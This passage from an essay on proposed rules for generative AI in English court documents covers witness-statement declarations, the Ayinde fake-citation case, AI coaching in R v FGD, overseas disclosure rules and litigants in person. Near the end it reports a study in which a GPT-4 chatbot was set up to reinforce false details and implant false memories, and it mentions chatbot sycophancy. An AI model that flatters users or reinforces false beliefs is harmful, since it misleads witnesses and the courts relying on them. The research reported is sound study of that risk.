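The note's definition of generative AI excludes tools that correct spelling or grammar, transcribe, translate or format text, provided they do not generate substantive content. It also excludes ordinary search engines and dedicated legal research software. Lawyers may use generative AI to write chronologies and summarise documents and transcripts, subject to strict limits on confidential material. They may also use it for work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting a witness's evidence. A solicitor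 in Sydney could therefore have AI summarise a file of emails before interviewing a witness, but could not ask it to turn the interview notes into a statement.

The note lets a party ask the court for permission to depart from the ban, but only in exceptional cases and only for an annexure or exhibit (a document attached to the evidence), not for the text of the statement itself. The application must explain what the party wants to use AI for and what benefit it expects. It must also name the program and version, state whether the program is closed-source or open-source, and describe any privacy or confidentiality settings. The witness does not have to make the disclosure for an attached document that was not created for the case. For example, a witness can attach a company's old marketing brochure containing AI-generated text without disclosing how the company produced it.

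The regime has since spread to smaller cases and into the court rules. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* has applied SC Gen 23 to all proceedings in that court since 12 January 2026. The Local Court and the District Court both adopted SC Gen 23 with any later amendments, so the Supreme Court's changes apply in both courts automatically. The legal publisher By Lawyers also reports a new rule, 35.3B, on generative AI in affidavits, as part of wider amendments that cover witness statements, written submissions and expert reports.

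New South Wales shows that a court system can apply such a rule to cases of every size, but it offers less support for the reasoning behind the English proposal. Neilson (2024), in *‘Not a substitute’*, reported that Bell defended the restrictions as a way to keep inaccuracies and "laziness" out of the legal profession. Those concerns are mainly about lawyers and would apply equally to a skeleton argument. The note comes closer to the English rationale where it requires evidence to reflect "a person's own knowledge, not AI-generated content". But that requirement concerns knowledge rather than wording, and a witness can know every fact in a statement that software has phrased.

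### Why single out AI?

Solicitors have always reworded what witnesses tell them. Suppose a solicitor in a County Court claim spends an afternoon turning a rambling interview into twenty tidy paragraphs, while in another claim a solicitor's software turns a similar interview into almost identical paragraphs in a few seconds. The judge has the same difficulty with both statements, because neither shows how the witness originally spoke, but the proposed declaration would concern only the software-written one.

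The Civil Justice Council's working group said in February that the relationship between what the rules allow lawyers to do and the use of AI "bears examination". By June, it had accepted that many of the concerns about AI and evidence were not new, according to Legal Futures.

Supporters can reply that lawyers, unlike chatbots, are responsible for what they draft. Lawyers have professional duties not to mislead the court, and in the Business and Property Courts they must keep a record of the interview and stay within it. This reply is persuasive when a witness uses a chatbot alone, because no lawyer may ever learn what the original draft contained. It is much weaker when a solicitor uses AI on interview notes and checks the result against them, because the solicitor still has the same duties and is still responsible for the statement.

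The Bar Council's point about suggested text is a better reply. A solicitor who notices a gap in the tenant's story can ring the tenant and ask an open question. A chatbot given only the notes and told to write a complete account may fill the gap with something plausible. The tenant then has to notice the addition in a text that otherwise seems familiar. Solicitors can make the same mistake, and PD 57AC exists partly because they did. The risk from AI also depends on how often chatbots make such additions and how often witnesses accept them, which researchers can test by experiment.

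The witnesses in *Godwin* could not demonstrate what ChatGPT had done because the drafts were missing. A witness who had kept the original and the chatbot's version could have shown the judge every change. Supporters might contrast these witnesses with a solicitor, who can explain why a sentence changed. But legal privilege normally keeps a solicitor's drafts from the judge, so AI may sometimes leave better evidence of what changed.

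The Court of Appeal dealt with a related problem in *R v FGD*, the criminal case from June 2026. According to Reed Smith, a search of the complainant's phone had revealed AI-generated practice questions for cross-examination, with suggested answers. The court applied the existing ban on coaching witnesses, which it said covered coaching "by any means", and so by a chatbot as well as a person. It also warned that witnesses should be firmly discouraged from using AI to prepare their evidence because, as CMS reports, this created a risk of unfairness that in an extreme case might lead a court to consider excluding the evidence.

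The same approach would suit witness statements. If judges need to know whose words they are reading, the natural remedy is a confirmation that covers all outside help, including the solicitor's, and names AI as an example. Witnesses in the Business and Property Courts already sign most of what this would require. The working group proposed a declaration about AI alone because its remit was limited, which does not mean that a solicitor's rewording is harmless.

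There is still a practical case for the narrower rule. A solicitor's rewriting takes time and money, which limits how much most witnesses receive, whereas anyone with a phone can now have an entire statement rewritten for almost nothing. The rule committee could reasonably deal with the newer, faster-growing practice first. But if it stopped there, a County Court witness could truthfully declare that no AI had influenced the statement, and the judge would still not know whether any of the sentences were the witness's own.

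## The argument that existing duties are enough

Judges already let solicitors reword a witness's account, because solicitors have professional duties and the other side can cross-examine the witness. Opponents of an AI declaration think these safeguards can deal with AI as well, since somebody answers for each court document and the opposing party can test it. The Civil Justice Council accepted this argument for most court documents in February 2026 and kept to that view in October. It also considered the argument for witness statements, but decided in the end that they needed something more.

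### Documents that lawyers write

The argument is easiest to make for statements of case, which a regulated lawyer prepares and someone verifies with a statement of truth. The Civil Justice Council noted in its interim report that lawyers increasingly use AI to summarise background material for these documents, put it in date order and produce appendices. Garfield Law uses an AI platform to write simple court papers, including the particulars of claim that set out a claimant's case. The Solicitors Regulation Authority required the firm to designate solicitors who remain accountable, and a human lawyer oversees the documents. The judge would learn from a declaration that software had drafted one of Garfield's claims, but would still turn to the responsible solicitor about any mistake in it.

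A declaration would also have to specify which uses of AI count. The working group gave three examples of uses that a rule might cover: generating text that asserts facts, administrative uses such as spelling correction, and using research software to find legal sources or generate legal argument. Its members disagreed about whether research software should concern them. They also worried that any statement that went beyond acknowledging responsibility would raise more questions for the court and add to delays. For example, a defendant who read that the claimant's barrister had used AI might demand to know which tool was used and for which paragraphs, even if every paragraph was correct.

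The group proposed the same treatment for skeleton arguments, although they carry no statement of truth. It also proposed it for chronologies, lists of issues and case summaries. This matches the judiciary's October 2025 guidance to judges, which the Council quoted. Under that guidance, lawyers who use AI responsibly have no reason to mention it, although this depends on context. Judges may sometimes need to ask lawyers to confirm that they have independently checked any research or citations from a chatbot.

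The Council exempted disclosure lists because lawyers already use software routinely to find relevant documents, and it knew of no dispute about this that had needed a judge. Courts have accepted such software since *Pyrrho Investments v MWB* in 2016. The Council acknowledged that newer AI tools raise questions of their own, such as whether a party must reveal its prompts and how it tested them. It also accepted that people may check the system during testing and then leave the final search to the software. But a lack of disputes does not show that the searches are good, because a party that never receives a relevant document may not know that the search missed it. The Council therefore had weaker support for this exemption than for the one covering pleadings.

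### Invented cases in *Ayinde*

The High Court's judgment in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) gives the fullest account of lawyers' duties when they use AI. It dealt with two unrelated cases in which lawyers had put false legal authorities before the court.

In the first case, a man was challenging a London council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness. His barrister's written grounds cited five cases that did not exist. One had a reference number that belonged to a real judgment about a charity's business rates. The grounds also stated that the council had to provide accommodation during the review, whereas under the Housing Act it "may" do so. The council's solicitor could not find the five cases and asked for copies. The barrister drafted a reply that described the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the law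 centre acting for the man sent it. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and required a referral to their regulators.

The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank and a related company. A schedule prepared for the judge listed 45 citations from the claimant's side, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. Many of the real cases did not contain the quoted words or support the point. The claimant had found the material with public AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

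The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they rely on them. A lawyer who uses someone else's AI research has the same duty. The court compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. It based these duties on the existing codes of conduct, which forbid lawyers to mislead the court and require competent work.

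The court also set out what a judge can do when lawyers fail in these duties:

- criticise the lawyer publicly
- make a costs order, including a "wasted costs" order that makes lawyers pay for the expense their own conduct has caused
- strike out the case
- refer the lawyer to the regulator
- start contempt proceedings, which can lead to up to two years in prison
- refer the matter to the police.

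Contempt requires proof that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so carelessness does not qualify. In the worst cases, a lawyer who deliberately puts false material before a court commits the offence of perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. The court added that public criticism alone would rarely be enough in response to fake material.

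The barrister in the first case denied using AI tools for her research, but later accepted that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. In the court's view, either she had deliberately included fake citations, or she had used AI and her denial in a signed witness statement was untrue. Both would be contempt, but the court decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were unanswered questions about her training and supervision. It referred her to her regulator. The solicitor in the second case had not known that the citations were false, so the court found no basis for contempt proceedings and referred him to his regulator too.

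*Ayinde* supports the Council's exemptions. The court could act against the barrister without deciding whether AI had written her grounds, because she was responsible for the citations wherever they came from. A rule about AI use would first have required proof that she had used it. A declaration might have helped more in the bank case, since a solicitor who had to say how AI had contributed would have had a reason to ask his client about the research.

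The judgment offers less support for the argument when it comes to preventing misuse. Professional bodies had already published plenty of guidance on AI, but the High Court concluded that guidance alone was "insufficient to address the misuse". It called for practical measures from regulators and the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers, but did not ask for a declaration on court documents.

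### Courts that ask for disclosure anyway

Some American courts have chosen differently. Since 3 September 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, a federal trial court, has required parties who use generative AI to prepare a brief (a written legal argument, much like a skeleton argument) to disclose this on its first page. The court's *2024 Local Rules Amendments* (2024) require them to identify the AI-written parts only if the judge asks.

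José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, required much more in an order of 15 May 2025, which the Civil Justice Council quoted. Anyone who used generative AI to prepare a document for one of his cases had to disclose that, identify the generated passages and name the tool. They also had to explain how they used it and certify that they had verified every citation. The order also applied to people without lawyers, and penalties could include fines and a referral to the state bar.

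Such orders can be very broad. The US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Standing Order* (2025), revised that October, requires disclosure of AI used "in any capacity" to prepare a document. The prescribed form states that the document "was generated with the assistance of" the named tool. A lawyer who used AI only to search a folder of emails would apparently have to sign that statement about a brief they had written themselves.

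These orders are no longer rare. The law firm Ropes & Gray tracks American court measures on AI, and by December 2025 it had tagged 190 entries as requiring disclosure or verification, 479 as suggesting cautious use, and only five as prohibiting AI.

American lawyers have criticised the orders from early on. In a 2023 article in the journal *Judicature*, Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown questioned the need for disclosure and certification. They argued that existing rules already dealt with the misuse of AI and that a patchwork of orders from individual judges could discourage legitimate uses. The main existing rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs a court paper certifies that they have made reasonable enquiries into its facts and law.

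The criticism applies to an early certificate, the *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, used in cases before Judge Brantley Starr of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas. Lawyers who signed it certified either that generative AI would not draft any part of a filing or that a human would check whatever it drafted. They could sign whether or not they used AI, so the judge could not tell from the certificate whether they had. It did remind lawyers to check their work, but they had to do that anyway.

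The Texas disclosure rule has had practical consequences, however. In *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), the court found that the claimant's lawyer had used generative AI in a response to the other side's application for judgment without a trial and had not disclosed it. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) reported that the judge sanctioned him for breaking both the disclosure rule and Rule 11, not for fake citations. Critics can point out that Rule 11 applied regardless of the newer rule, but supporters can answer that a missing notice on a first page is much easier to prove than an inadequate enquiry, at least once the use of AI is known.

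General duties have not stopped the problem in America either. When the Eastern District of Texas planned to revise its rule on AI, effective December 2025, it reported a growing number of filings containing unchecked AI output. According to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*, the court also affirmed that Rule 11 applies however someone prepares a filing.

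As the Civil Justice Council described it, Singapore does not require lawyers to disclose AI use at the outset, but the court may later ask someone who used AI to declare that they followed the official guidance, which stresses accuracy. Judges can therefore limit their questions to documents that look wrong, and most lawyers never have to make a declaration. England and Wales already have a similar arrangement for lawyers' documents, since under the judicial guidance, judges are expected to ask about AI research when they need to.

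### From lawyers' documents to witnesses

Opponents of a declaration for witness statements rely on three safeguards that the working group itself identified in June 2026: the statement of truth, disclosure and cross-examination. They can also cite the rule that a statement should be in the witness's own words. According to the White Book, that rule may already prevent the use of generative AI in drafting statements under both PD 32 and the stricter PD 57AC.

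If that view is right, a declaration would prohibit almost nothing new. A witness who let a chatbot write their statement would already be in breach, and a witness who ignored the existing rules might well ignore a declaration too. But the White Book says only that the rules "appear" or "seem" to prevent such use, and it is a commentary that does not bind judges. PD 32 requires the witness's own words only "if practicable" and does not mention AI. A solicitor could honestly conclude that software may polish a paragraph so long as it adds no substance. Clearer guidance could remove that doubt without requiring a signed declaration.

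The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers shared the Council's aim but opposed the declaration on practical grounds. It pointed out that AI may have generated the documents witnesses rely on when they write their statements, and it feared that this would lead to challenges, according to Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"*. For example, an injured claimant might refresh their memory from a hospital letter that a doctor had dictated to an AI system. The defendant could then attack the declaration instead of the account of the accident.

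### The practice questions in *R v FGD*

*R v FGD* (2026), a Court of Appeal case about AI coaching, tested whether a criminal trial can cope when a witness has used AI without telling anyone. The complainant was the only prosecution witness in a rape trial in Lewes. During cross-examination, the defence challenged the complainant about where they had been at a particular time. The complainant went home, searched their cloud storage and returned with screenshots. The defence asked to see everything on the phone, and the judge ordered a full download.

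The download included two documents, which summarised what the complainant remembered of the night and listed 24 questions a defence lawyer was likely to ask, with suggested answers. The questions came under headings such as consent, physical evidence and the complainant's behaviour afterwards. An introduction said the documents would show the complainant "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The complainant said they had put material into AI to prepare for court. The defence did not accept that AI had written the documents, but the appeal proceeded on the basis that it had. The judges did not know what prompts the complainant had used.

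The defence argued that cross-examination could no longer separate the complainant's evidence from someone else's. The trial judge agreed that this was coaching, decided that a fair trial was impossible and stayed the case, so it could not continue. The prosecution appealed.

English law allows witnesses to be familiarised with giving evidence but prohibits coaching. The law firm Dechert explains that familiarisation covers the general process of giving evidence and the roles of the people in court, while coaching deals with the disputed topics, including what the witness might answer. The leading case is *R v Momodou* (2005), in which staff at an immigration detention centre had received training before they gave evidence about a disturbance there. Lord Justice Judge warned that even an honest witness may shift the emphasis of their evidence after training, while a dishonest one will quickly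 learn how to improve it.

On appeal, the prosecution did not dispute that the AI documents amounted to forbidden coaching. It argued that the trial judge should have considered other remedies, such as an adjournment, a new jury, or recalling the complainant for questions about the documents. The defence replied that the suggested answers concerned the most important evidence, so the jury could never tell how far they had influenced it.

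The Court of Appeal reversed the stay and ordered a new trial. Lady Justice May gave two main reasons, in addition to the principle that a stay is a last resort. First, the complainant had given their main account in a recorded police interview, apparently years before they turned to AI, and had also texted friends at the time. The jury would therefore only need to compare the answers in cross-examination with the AI documents. Second, coaching normally happens in private and leaves no full record, but here the prosecution and defence could show the jury everything the AI "coach" had provided.

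The court warned witnesses that using AI could lead to their evidence being excluded. It added that complainants in sexual cases could expose themselves to a wider search of their online lives and might put private information into a public AI system. The court was uneasy about the breadth of the order to download the phone, but accepted that the download had produced highly relevant documents.

### What a criminal appeal can show about civil statements

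The rule against coaching also applies in civil trials. Lady Justice May said that witness training is forbidden "in all jurisdictions", which is why Peters & Peters' *Don't prompt the witness* (2026) urged civil litigators to pay close attention. Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI* (2026) says the ban covers both civil and criminal proceedings. The appeal was criminal, so her remark about other courts was not needed for the decision, but these firms treat it as settled law.

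Civil judges have also shown they can deal with a coached witness under their existing powers. Bristows' *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026) describes *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta*, a case earlier that year in which a claimant received live coaching during cross-examination through smart glasses connected to his phone. The judge rejected all of his evidence, including his written statement, without needing a declaration about technology to do so.

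*FGD* is a less reliable guide to how a civil court would cope with an AI-drafted statement. The criminal trial could continue because the complainant had given their original account on video before any AI was involved. A civil witness usually has no such recording, and the written statement serves as the main evidence. If a chatbot rewrites it, the judge may have no earlier account to compare it with.

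The ban on coaching may also not cover ordinary drafting help. The complainant in *FGD* had a set of suggested answers for the witness box, whereas a tenant who asks a chatbot to tidy up a statement about a broken boiler has no rehearsed answers. The civil rules also let a solicitor do much of the same tidying. Still, Reed Smith warns that AI-generated chronologies and practice questions can change how a civil witness remembers or presents events. A rewritten statement could have the same effect, because the witness will reread it before the trial.

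Finally, the court learned about the AI documents only because the complainant brought in screenshots and the judge ordered an unusually broad search. Civil judges are unlikely to order a full phone download in a minor dispute, such as one over a boiler. The complainant explained the documents when asked, which suggests that a direct question can work with some witnesses, although by then the defence already had the documents.

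### Checking a citation and checking a memory

The duty in *Ayinde* works because a lawyer can take definite steps to fulfil it. They can look up the case, read the passage and delete the citation if it is wrong. The opposing lawyer can also check the citation, as the council's solicitor did. The false citations in the bank case could be checked this way too, even though some of them appeared in witness statements.

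Suppose instead that a chatbot has added to the tenant's statement that the landlord "apologised" for the broken boiler. No database records whether he did. The solicitor can ask the tenant, but the tenant has read the sentence and may sincerely think they remember an apology. The solicitor can also look for a text message or an email, though many conversations leave no written trace. In the Business and Property Courts, a solicitor who has kept the required record of the interview can at least see that the word was not in it. Elsewhere the solicitor may have no such record. If the tenant used the chatbot before the first meeting, even a careful note of that meeting may contain the apology.

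Cross-examination has a similar limit. It can expose a witness who contradicts a document or cannot supply details they should know, but is less likely to expose one who has come to believe a plausible sentence in their statement. In *Godwin v Godwin*, the judge knew that ChatGPT had been used on the statements but still could not establish what it had changed.

Lawyers' own documents are not always easy to check either. The Civil Justice Council warned that AI tools reproduce errors and biases from their training data, and that these may be harder to spot than invented cases. A lawyer who has verified every citation can still miss a slant in the summary of the background to a dispute. The lawyer named on the document can take responsibility for that summary, because they can compare it with the papers and rewrite it, but they cannot take responsibility for a client's memory in the same way.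 The Council's February proposal for pre-trial witness statements is therefore hard to defend, because it would have treated a lawyer's name on a client's statement as a sufficient safeguard.

A declaration would give the judge one more signed assurance, only as reliable as the witness's honesty and understanding, and would not make memory any easier to check. Its main benefit would come earlier, when the solicitor had to ask the witness whether AI had helped with their account. Opponents can argue that an existing rule should already prompt that question, since PD 32 requires every witness statement to describe how it was prepared. If the rule committee added AI to the examples in that rule, solicitors would have to ask about it, and witnesses would report what they had done without judging whether it had "influenced" their evidence.

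## The argument for letting people use AI to give their evidence

A solicitor can ask witnesses how they wrote their statements, but many people in the civil courts have no solicitor. These litigants in person have to work out what the court needs to know, write it down and sign it themselves. A chatbot may be the first help they have had with this, so a strict rule against AI could harm them most.

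If the tenant with the broken boiler had a solicitor, a ban on AI would make little difference, because the solicitor would put the tenant's account in order by hand. Without a solicitor, the tenant would lose the only help available, and might file two angry pages that never give the date of the first complaint, or might give up on the claim.

The judiciary's October 2025 guidance, which the Civil Justice Council quoted in its interim report, says that AI chatbots "may be the only source of advice or assistance some litigants receive". It adds that litigants can rarely check a chatbot's legal information and may not know that chatbots make mistakes. Under the guidance, a judge who suspects that a litigant has used a chatbot should ask about it, find out what checks the litigant made and explain that litigants are responsible for what they put before the court.

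In a speech to legal regulators in the autumn of 2026, Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the Council's working group on AI, said that a real lawyer would be far better than a chatbot, but that many people using chatbots "would never see a real lawyer" (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). He said that what they got from AI was "better than what they had before". Judges often found that these litigants explained their cases more clearly and made more relevant points than they would have alone.

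Birss was talking about how litigants explain their cases, but the same help can do harm in a witness statement. A chatbot might usefully tell the tenant that a landlord's duty to repair can depend on whether the tenant reported the fault. If it then writes that the tenant "reported the fault by telephone on 3 March", the claim looks stronger but the evidence may be less reliable. A solicitor should know to keep legal advice separate from the witness's account. A litigant in person may get both in one conversation with a chatbot, without knowing that the court treats them differently.

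### How much chatbots help

Researchers have not yet established how much AI improves access to justice. Holli Sargeant, a Cambridge academic, reviewed the evidence on AI in administrative, civil and family justice for the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust. She found plenty of evidence about efficiency but very little about whether AI enabled people to seek justice (Jones, 2026, *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*). Only seven of the 45 tools she focused on had any public evaluation data. Birss's remarks are therefore useful as a senior judge's impression, but they do not measure the benefit.

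Sargeant also analysed more than 3,800 queries that over 1,000 people submitted to a legal tool running on GPT-4, a model from 2023. About 70% of the queries contained no factual context. Two-thirds asked for legal information and the rest asked what to do. Jones presents this as evidence that ordinary people are not benefiting from AI, but the figures only describe how people phrased their questions, and a vague question can still get a useful answer.

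The finding is more worrying for witness statements. If the tenant types only "write my statement about the boiler", the chatbot has almost nothing to work from, so it may ask for details or invent them. People who struggle to set out the facts need the most help, but they are also most at risk of having invented details in their statements.

AI may also make disputes more bitter. Hilborne (2026), in *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”*, describes a report warning that litigants' use of AI could undermine attempts "to de-escalate conflict" in the family justice system. Family courts have their own rules, but the same could happen in civil disputes, such as those between neighbours over a fence.

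### What the Council did about litigants in person

The working group's terms of reference covered lawyers and experts, so its February proposals left out litigants in person. The Civil Justice Council said they needed separate treatment because they have no professional regulator, whereas judges can rely on a lawyer's professional duties. Litigants in person must not knowingly mislead the court, but even scrupulous ones can present material that is legally wrong, as they did before chatbots existed.

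The group also thought that discouraging litigants from using AI would be undesirable as a matter of policy, because AI could improve access to justice. It expected many litigants to use AI for court documents without appreciating the risks.

The group wrote that a declaration that AI had helped with a document might at least warn the judge that the material could be inaccurate or fictitious, although litigants might ignore the requirement. It reached no conclusion. Unlike the declaration the group proposed for trial witness statements, this one would have let litigants use AI if they disclosed it.

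Legal Futures reported that the group, in its update on the consultation, described litigants in person as posing "distinct and evolving challenges". Respondents had asked for guidance even though the subject was outside the group's remit. The final report therefore recommended that the Council work with the rule committee to consider guidance "as a matter of urgency", according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Carolino adds that the committee would then revise the new practice direction as needed in light of the Council's recommendations.

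It is unclear whether the witness declaration would bind a litigant in person who gives evidence. Legal Futures and Local Government Lawyer both describe it as a duty on witnesses of fact, and neither mentions an exemption for people without lawyers. A tenant who sues a landlord and describes a broken boiler is a witness of fact, so on a literal reading the tenant would have to sign. But the terms of reference excluded litigants' own use of AI, and the group separately recommended looking at that subject later. It therefore seems unlikely that the group meant the declaration to settle such an important part of it.

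The rule committee will have to say which reading is right. If the declaration does apply, people without lawyers, like the parties in *Godwin v Godwin*, would have to decide whether a chatbot had "influenced" their evidence. Law360 reported that lawyers are unsure what that word covers, so a litigant could easily get it wrong in good faith.

Northern Ireland has already brought litigants in person within its rules. Its practice direction on AI in civil proceedings takes effect on 6 January 2027 and applies to parties, witnesses and lawyers, according to Irish Legal News' *Lady Chief Justice issues practice direction on the use of AI*. Anyone who relies on material produced with AI must independently review and verify it first, and a check by a second AI system does not count. Judges can order people to disclose whether and how they used AI. If someone breaks the rules, the court may reject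 the document or exclude the evidence.

In *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland's new AI Practice Direction*, the barrister John Keers welcomes much of this but worries that people without lawyers, who have the same obligations as lawyers, may be less able to meet them. He is right about legal research, because a litigant may not know where to look up a judgment or how to tell whether it supports their point. Checking facts is different, because the tenant can tell whether the landlord called on a Tuesday without doing any legal research. The tenant still needs to read the draft closely and understand it.

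### Page limits

AI also makes it easy to write too much. Rose says judges are struggling to cope with litigants in person who use it to draft their claims, and mentions one litigant who filed a 300-page skeleton argument. Birss suggested a limit of perhaps five pages for explaining a case, with as many exhibits as the litigant wanted. He pointed out that the Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal and some business courts already have page limits, while lower courts have none. "I propose to do it," he said, a month before he was due to become Master of the Rolls.

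A page limit is attractive because nobody has to find out how the litigant wrote the document. A litigant could even use AI to cut a long account to five pages. Birss thinks AI can safely summarise a text the user already knows well, and people usually know their own dispute well.

The suggestion would help much less with evidence. It concerns the outline of the case, and a short witness statement can contain as many invented details as a long one. If litigants can attach unlimited exhibits, they may also move some of the 295 cut pages into them.

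### People who find writing difficult

In February the working group proposed leaving accessibility software unrestricted, along with other administrative uses of AI. A witness with dyslexia could dictate a statement and have software correct the spelling. A blind witness could have the draft read aloud. The exemption did not cover software that generated substantive content.

Some witnesses need more help than that. A warehouse worker with a learning disability, for example, might remember an accident well but describe it in fragments and out of order. AI could put the fragments in order and turn them into plain sentences. Under the February wording, a solicitor who used AI this way could not have signed the declaration, though one who reworded the account by hand could have. The rule would have denied this witness a useful tool without ensuring that the words were his own.

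The October wording is more permissive, since making the sentences clearer and putting them in a better order may not change the substance. The worker would still have to notice any change to the substance. If "the ladder slipped" became "the ladder was faulty", someone who reads with difficulty might miss the change and then sign an untrue declaration.

People with little schooling may speak clearly but dread writing for a court. In principle the "own words" rule helps them, because it does not require good prose and a judge can overlook bad spelling. But it gives no guidance on what to include. Transcription would help, since the witness could talk instead of writing and keep every "I think" and "about". Software might also ask open questions, such as "What happened next?", and transcribe the answers. That would be close to what solicitors are expected to do under PD 57AC, provided the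 software did not suggest or rewrite the answers.

More extensive help from AI can hide a litigant's need for other support. Rose reports that Birss warned that AI might mask litigants' mental capacity. A judge who reads a confused statement may realise that the litigant cannot run the case alone. If a chatbot has made the statement fluent, the judge might not realise this until the hearing, when the litigant has to answer questions without the chatbot.

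### Statements in other languages

When a witness makes a statement in another language, the translator who certifies the English version must also sign the original. The Civil Justice Council described AI translation as well established and did not want to discourage its appropriate use by unrepresented parties, who may have no access to a paid translator.

The Council's consultation covered human translators who use AI, and public translation tools that a party names and the other side can check. The working group asked whether anyone needed to enquire further once a human translator had taken responsibility for the translation. It approached lawyers' own documents in the same way. Allowing only lawyers to use machine translation, which the group thought too restrictive, would certainly have excluded the people least able to pay a translator.

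Machine translation is easier to defend than letting a chatbot draft a statement, because the witness's original text still exists. If a Polish witness wrote that the landlord "said he would try" and the English version has "promised", anyone who reads both languages can find the mistake. A witness who reads no English cannot check the translation, and running the original through a translation tool again is a weaker check because the second version may repeat the error.

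Courts and tribunals will have to deal with texts produced using AI whatever the rule committee decides. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, discusses an immigration tribunal case about a witness's letter that ChatGPT had translated. The case raised questions about how much weight to give the letter and how to check documents before filing them. The tribunal has its own procedure, but a civil judge with a machine-translated statement would face the same questions.

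Legal Futures, Local Government Lawyer and Carolino mention no decision on translation in their accounts of the final report. Carolino says that the group opposed AI declarations other than those for witnesses of fact and experts, which suggests that translators would not need one. Unless the rule committee adopts the February idea, the certificate remains, and a litigant who has only a machine translation has no translator to sign it.

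The committee should also explain how the witness declaration applies to a translated statement. An accurate AI translation should not prevent a witness from signing the declaration, because the substance still comes from the witness even if AI produced every English word.

### Asking the court's permission

In February, the working group suggested giving courts an express power to let a party use AI for a specific purpose, which could have helped some witnesses. For example, a witness who has had a stroke might use software that expands a few typed words into full sentences. A judge could approve the software in advance, on condition that the witness kept the typed words for the other side to see. The witness would then know before the trial that they were allowed to use it. A court in New South Wales could not give this approval, because the rule there lets it permit AI only for documents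 attached to a statement.

However, a power to give permission could turn into an expectation that people ask for it. Litigants in person would then have to make another application before they could use the only help available to them. The final report did not recommend requiring parties to seek permission, according to Carolino, who gives no reason for the decision. One likely reason is the new focus on results. If no tool is off limits and only its effect on the substance matters, a judge cannot say much until the statement exists. Northern Ireland's direction does not require permission either. Keers counts this among its strengths, along with its recognition that AI can reduce costs and promote access to justice.

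The witness with the stroke could presumably still apply under the court's existing powers. A solicitor might think of that, but a litigant in person probably would not.

### The case against a polished account

Someone can accept that AI improves access to the courts and still object to its use in evidence. Suppose neither the tenant nor the landlord has a lawyer. The tenant's chatbot produces a calm, orderly statement with every date in place, while the landlord writes a rambling one himself. The judge may find the tenant more convincing because of how the statements are written rather than what happened with the boiler, and cannot allow for this without knowing that the tenant used a chatbot.

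A polished statement can also hurt the person who files it. The landlord may ask what the tenant meant by "persistent failure to remedy the defect", and the tenant may not be able to explain it. An honest witness can look dishonest when their speech does not match their statement. The mismatch will often be greatest for people who write little or speak English as a second language, who also have the most to gain from the help.

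But the objection about unfairness also applies to solicitors. If the landlord has one and the tenant does not, the landlord's statement will already be more polished, and a ban on AI would keep it that way. Disclosure would deal with the objection better than a ban. The tenant could say that a chatbot had helped, keep the original notes and let the judge assess the result, much as the working group had imagined when it considered a declaration for litigants in person. However, a tenant who admits that the chatbot influenced the substance cannot truthfully sign the October declaration, and neither Legal Futures nor Local Government Lawyer describes anything the tenant could sign instead.

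## Whether AI changes what a witness says

The case for a declaration depends on the claim that AI can change a witness's evidence and that the witness may sign the result without noticing. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested parts of this claim. AI could affect an account when a chatbot questions the witness or rewrites their words, or when software transcribes their speech. The research evidence is strongest for rewriting, although those experiments used essays and opinion pieces rather than witness statements.

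### Questions from a chatbot

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that the wording of a question can change what people remember. In a classic experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and her colleague Palmer showed people a video of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. The estimates varied with the verb used to describe the collision, such as "hit" or "bumped". Loftus later joined researchers at the MIT Media Lab to test whether questions from a chatbot have a similar effect.

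Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop, then randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. One group went straight to the memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these asked about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. One group answered in a written survey, one with a scripted chatbot and one with a chatbot running on GPT-4. Everyone took the memory test that day and again a week later.

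| Before the memory test | False details accepted the same day | False details accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Misleading questions alone doubled the errors, and the scripted chatbot did not cause significantly more than the survey. GPT-4 caused more because the researchers had told it to comment on each answer and reinforce the false details. When one participant agreed about the camera, the chatbot praised the answer and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. When another doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported having seen one. People in the GPT-4 group were also about twice as confident in their false memories as those who had answered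 no questions.

These results show what a chatbot can do when someone sets it up to mislead, but not how often an ordinary chatbot misleads people. A witness preparing a statement would not normally face planted details, but might guess wrongly and have the chatbot agree. Many chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Milne and May, in *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, say their continuing research on sycophantic systems has found less accurate recall and more errors, but they give no figures.

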